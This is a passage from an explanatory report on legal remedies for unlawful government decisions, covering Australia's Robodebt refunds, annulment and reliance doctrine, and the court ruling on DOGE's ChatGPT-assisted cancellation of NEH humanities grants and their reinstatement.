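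Even so, 125,000 is fewer than three in ten of the 433,000. Some of the others may have thought A$1,000 was not worth the trouble, and some may have wanted nothing more to do with the agency. The Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* concluded that the scheme had made many people less willing to deal with government services or trust them. If so, the scheme discouraged people from claiming compensation for it. Any compensation money left at the end goes back to the government.

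### What the refunds left behind

No payment can reverse a death, and Beach refers to "many documented cases" of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt demand. He wrote that the suffering was continuing and that no sum could ever be adequate. The second settlement added a category for people close to those who died, who can claim if the demand materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness because of it.

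Other people went without food, according to The New Daily, and many had to deal with private debt collectors. The Royal Commission's report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), describes people who were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". A refund in 2020 returned the A$2,000 someone had paid in 2017, but it did not undo the three years she had spent believing that she was in debt, or that her government thought she was a cheat.

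The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily puts the eventual cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so it probably includes money the government was never owed. Interest, compensation and costs alone come to about A$660 million.

### What it means to annul a decision

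When a court annuls a decision, it rules that the decision has no legal effect, usually from the day an official made it. Australia's High Court held in *Minister for Immigration v Bhardwaj* (2002) that a decision outside an official's legal powers is legally "no decision at all". On that view, a Robodebt never legally existed, and the government had no right to keep the money it had collected.

Annulment and compensation serve different purposes. In the benefits-office example, annulling the cut would restore the claimant's original $900, not the $800 of the counterfactual baseline. The office could then reduce the benefit to $800 by making a new, lawful decision. The claimant could recover the late fee on her rent only as compensation.

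Other people may have acted on the decision while it still looked valid. Suppose a woman sold her car to pay a Robodebt. When the government cancels the debt, she gets her money back, but the buyer keeps the car. He paid for it honestly and couldn't have known that the debt was invalid. If reversing a decision also reversed every transaction it had prompted, nobody could safely rely on official decisions.

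This protection can also benefit the state that made the mistake. In 1995 a court in New South Wales ordered Gregory Kable detained for six months under a statute written for him alone. The High Court struck down the statute in 1996. But in 2013 it held that he couldn't claim damages for false imprisonment, because the detention order had been valid until a court set it aside. Australian law gives this temporary validity to orders of its higher courts but generally not to officials' decisions, and this distinction helped the people with Robodebts.

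Some legal systems let judges choose how far back an annulment applies. The EU's Court of Justice can declare that certain effects of an annulled act remain in force. Since 2022, judges in England and Wales have had the option of annulling a decision for the future only, which would leave in place a benefit cut that had already been made.

The Robodebt settlement is a small example of reliance. To approve the second settlement, Beach had to set aside the 2021 orders that had approved the first. People had received A$112 million under those orders, and they kept it because the government agreed not to ask for it back. Beach also checked that setting the orders aside wouldn't harm anyone outside the case.

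Other agencies may also have relied on the results that the benefits office emailed them. If the housing department refused someone a flat because of the spreadsheet, that refusal is a separate decision. It normally stands until the department withdraws it or somebody challenges it, and by then another family may be living in the flat.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds research, books and archives. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) described in detail ChatGPT's role in the cancellations.

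The administration wanted to stop funding projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff had already rated recent grants as high, medium or low for promoting DEI, according to the plaintiffs' filing, the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026). Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, wanted to cancel more grants. One of them, Justin Fox, turned to the grants that the NEH staff had marked as not applicable.

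Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet, without the grant application, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they offered insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a project to digitize old books with movable flaps. Its explanation for the last one mentioned "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

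Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings to make the final lists, which gave a yes or no and a "DEI Rationale" for each grant. He showed the lists to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, without telling him where the rationales came from. McDonald asked DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale clearly showed that it had nothing to do with DEI. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then drafted the termination letters and sent them under McDonald's name.

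The outputs clearly fed into the decisions, but it is less clear how many decisions they changed. About 1,477 grants ended up on the lists for cancellation, and only about 40 awarded under President Biden survived. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". His request to DOGE also suggests that the lists included grants for which the stated reason amounted to a no. If DOGE cancelled those as readily as the others, ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for a decision that DOGE had already made. Comparing cancellation rates for the yes and no answers would help to settle this, and the spreadsheet of answers, which has more than 1,100 rows, is among the court exhibits.

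Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government on 7 May 2026 on three grounds, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* summarises. She found that the cancellations punished grantees for their perceived viewpoints, that they discriminated by characteristics such as race and sex, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. All three grounds could have applied even if Fox had read every description himself. Because they covered every grant, McMahon could annul the cancellations together without having to work out what would have happened to each grant if Fox had never used ChatGPT.

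The grantees could not have learned from their termination letters that ChatGPT had been used. One version cited the President's agenda and the need to reduce the bureaucracy, but mentioned neither DEI nor AI. The government first produced only 23 documents from NEH. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to hand over DOGE's records too, including a shared spreadsheet, and in January it produced about 3,700 documents. ChatGPT's answers survived because Fox had saved them in a spreadsheet. If he had only read them on his screen, the case would have depended much more on his memory.

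### Getting the grants back

In July 2025, long before she decided the case, McMahon suspended the cancellations and barred NEH from giving the funds to anyone else. But she didn't order NEH to pay. Only the Court of Federal Claims can do that, according to the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs. The limit also affects other grantees. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in August a federal appeals court blocked a freeze on climate and infrastructure grants but said that agencies can't be forced to pay.

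The May 2026 judgment required the government to rescind the cancellations permanently and not to reallocate the money. This should be simpler than correcting the benefit cuts, because NEH had already lawfully decided which projects to fund. Rescinding the cancellations restores those decisions, so nobody has to make them again.

The grants did not restart automatically. *Reinstatements of Terminated Awards* (2026), published by the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) on 17 June, requires each grantee to submit a form confirming that it still wants the grant and can finish the work. The grantee can draw funds only after NEH issues a revised notice, and NEH warned that processing all the forms might take several months. If a grantee doesn't respond by 30 November 2026, NEH may close the grant with April 2025 as its end date.

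NEH extends reinstated grants to make up for lost time, because many would already have expired under their original dates. A project with four months left when DOGE cancelled it gets those four months back, plus three more to restart. If NEH reinstates it at the end of June 2026, it runs until the end of January 2027.

NEH won't add any money for the disruption. It will reimburse grantees for eligible costs they incurred during the cancellation, even if they have since finished the project. This helps a university that could pay its researchers from other funds, but not a scholar who had to stop work and take another job. NEH can also refuse to reinstate a grant if the organisation can't find qualified people to do the work, so a team that broke up because of the unlawful cancellation could lose its grant permanently.

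There seems to be no public count of how many grants NEH has reinstated or how much it has paid. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In August McMahon ordered that 2.5% of the money stay in reserve for the plaintiffs' lawyers. They had asked for 15%, but she noted that any money held back would be unavailable for the work NEH had approved. Some grantees will have hired staff and spent money in reliance on her judgment before the appeal is decided, and it is unclear whether they could keep what they had received if the government wins.
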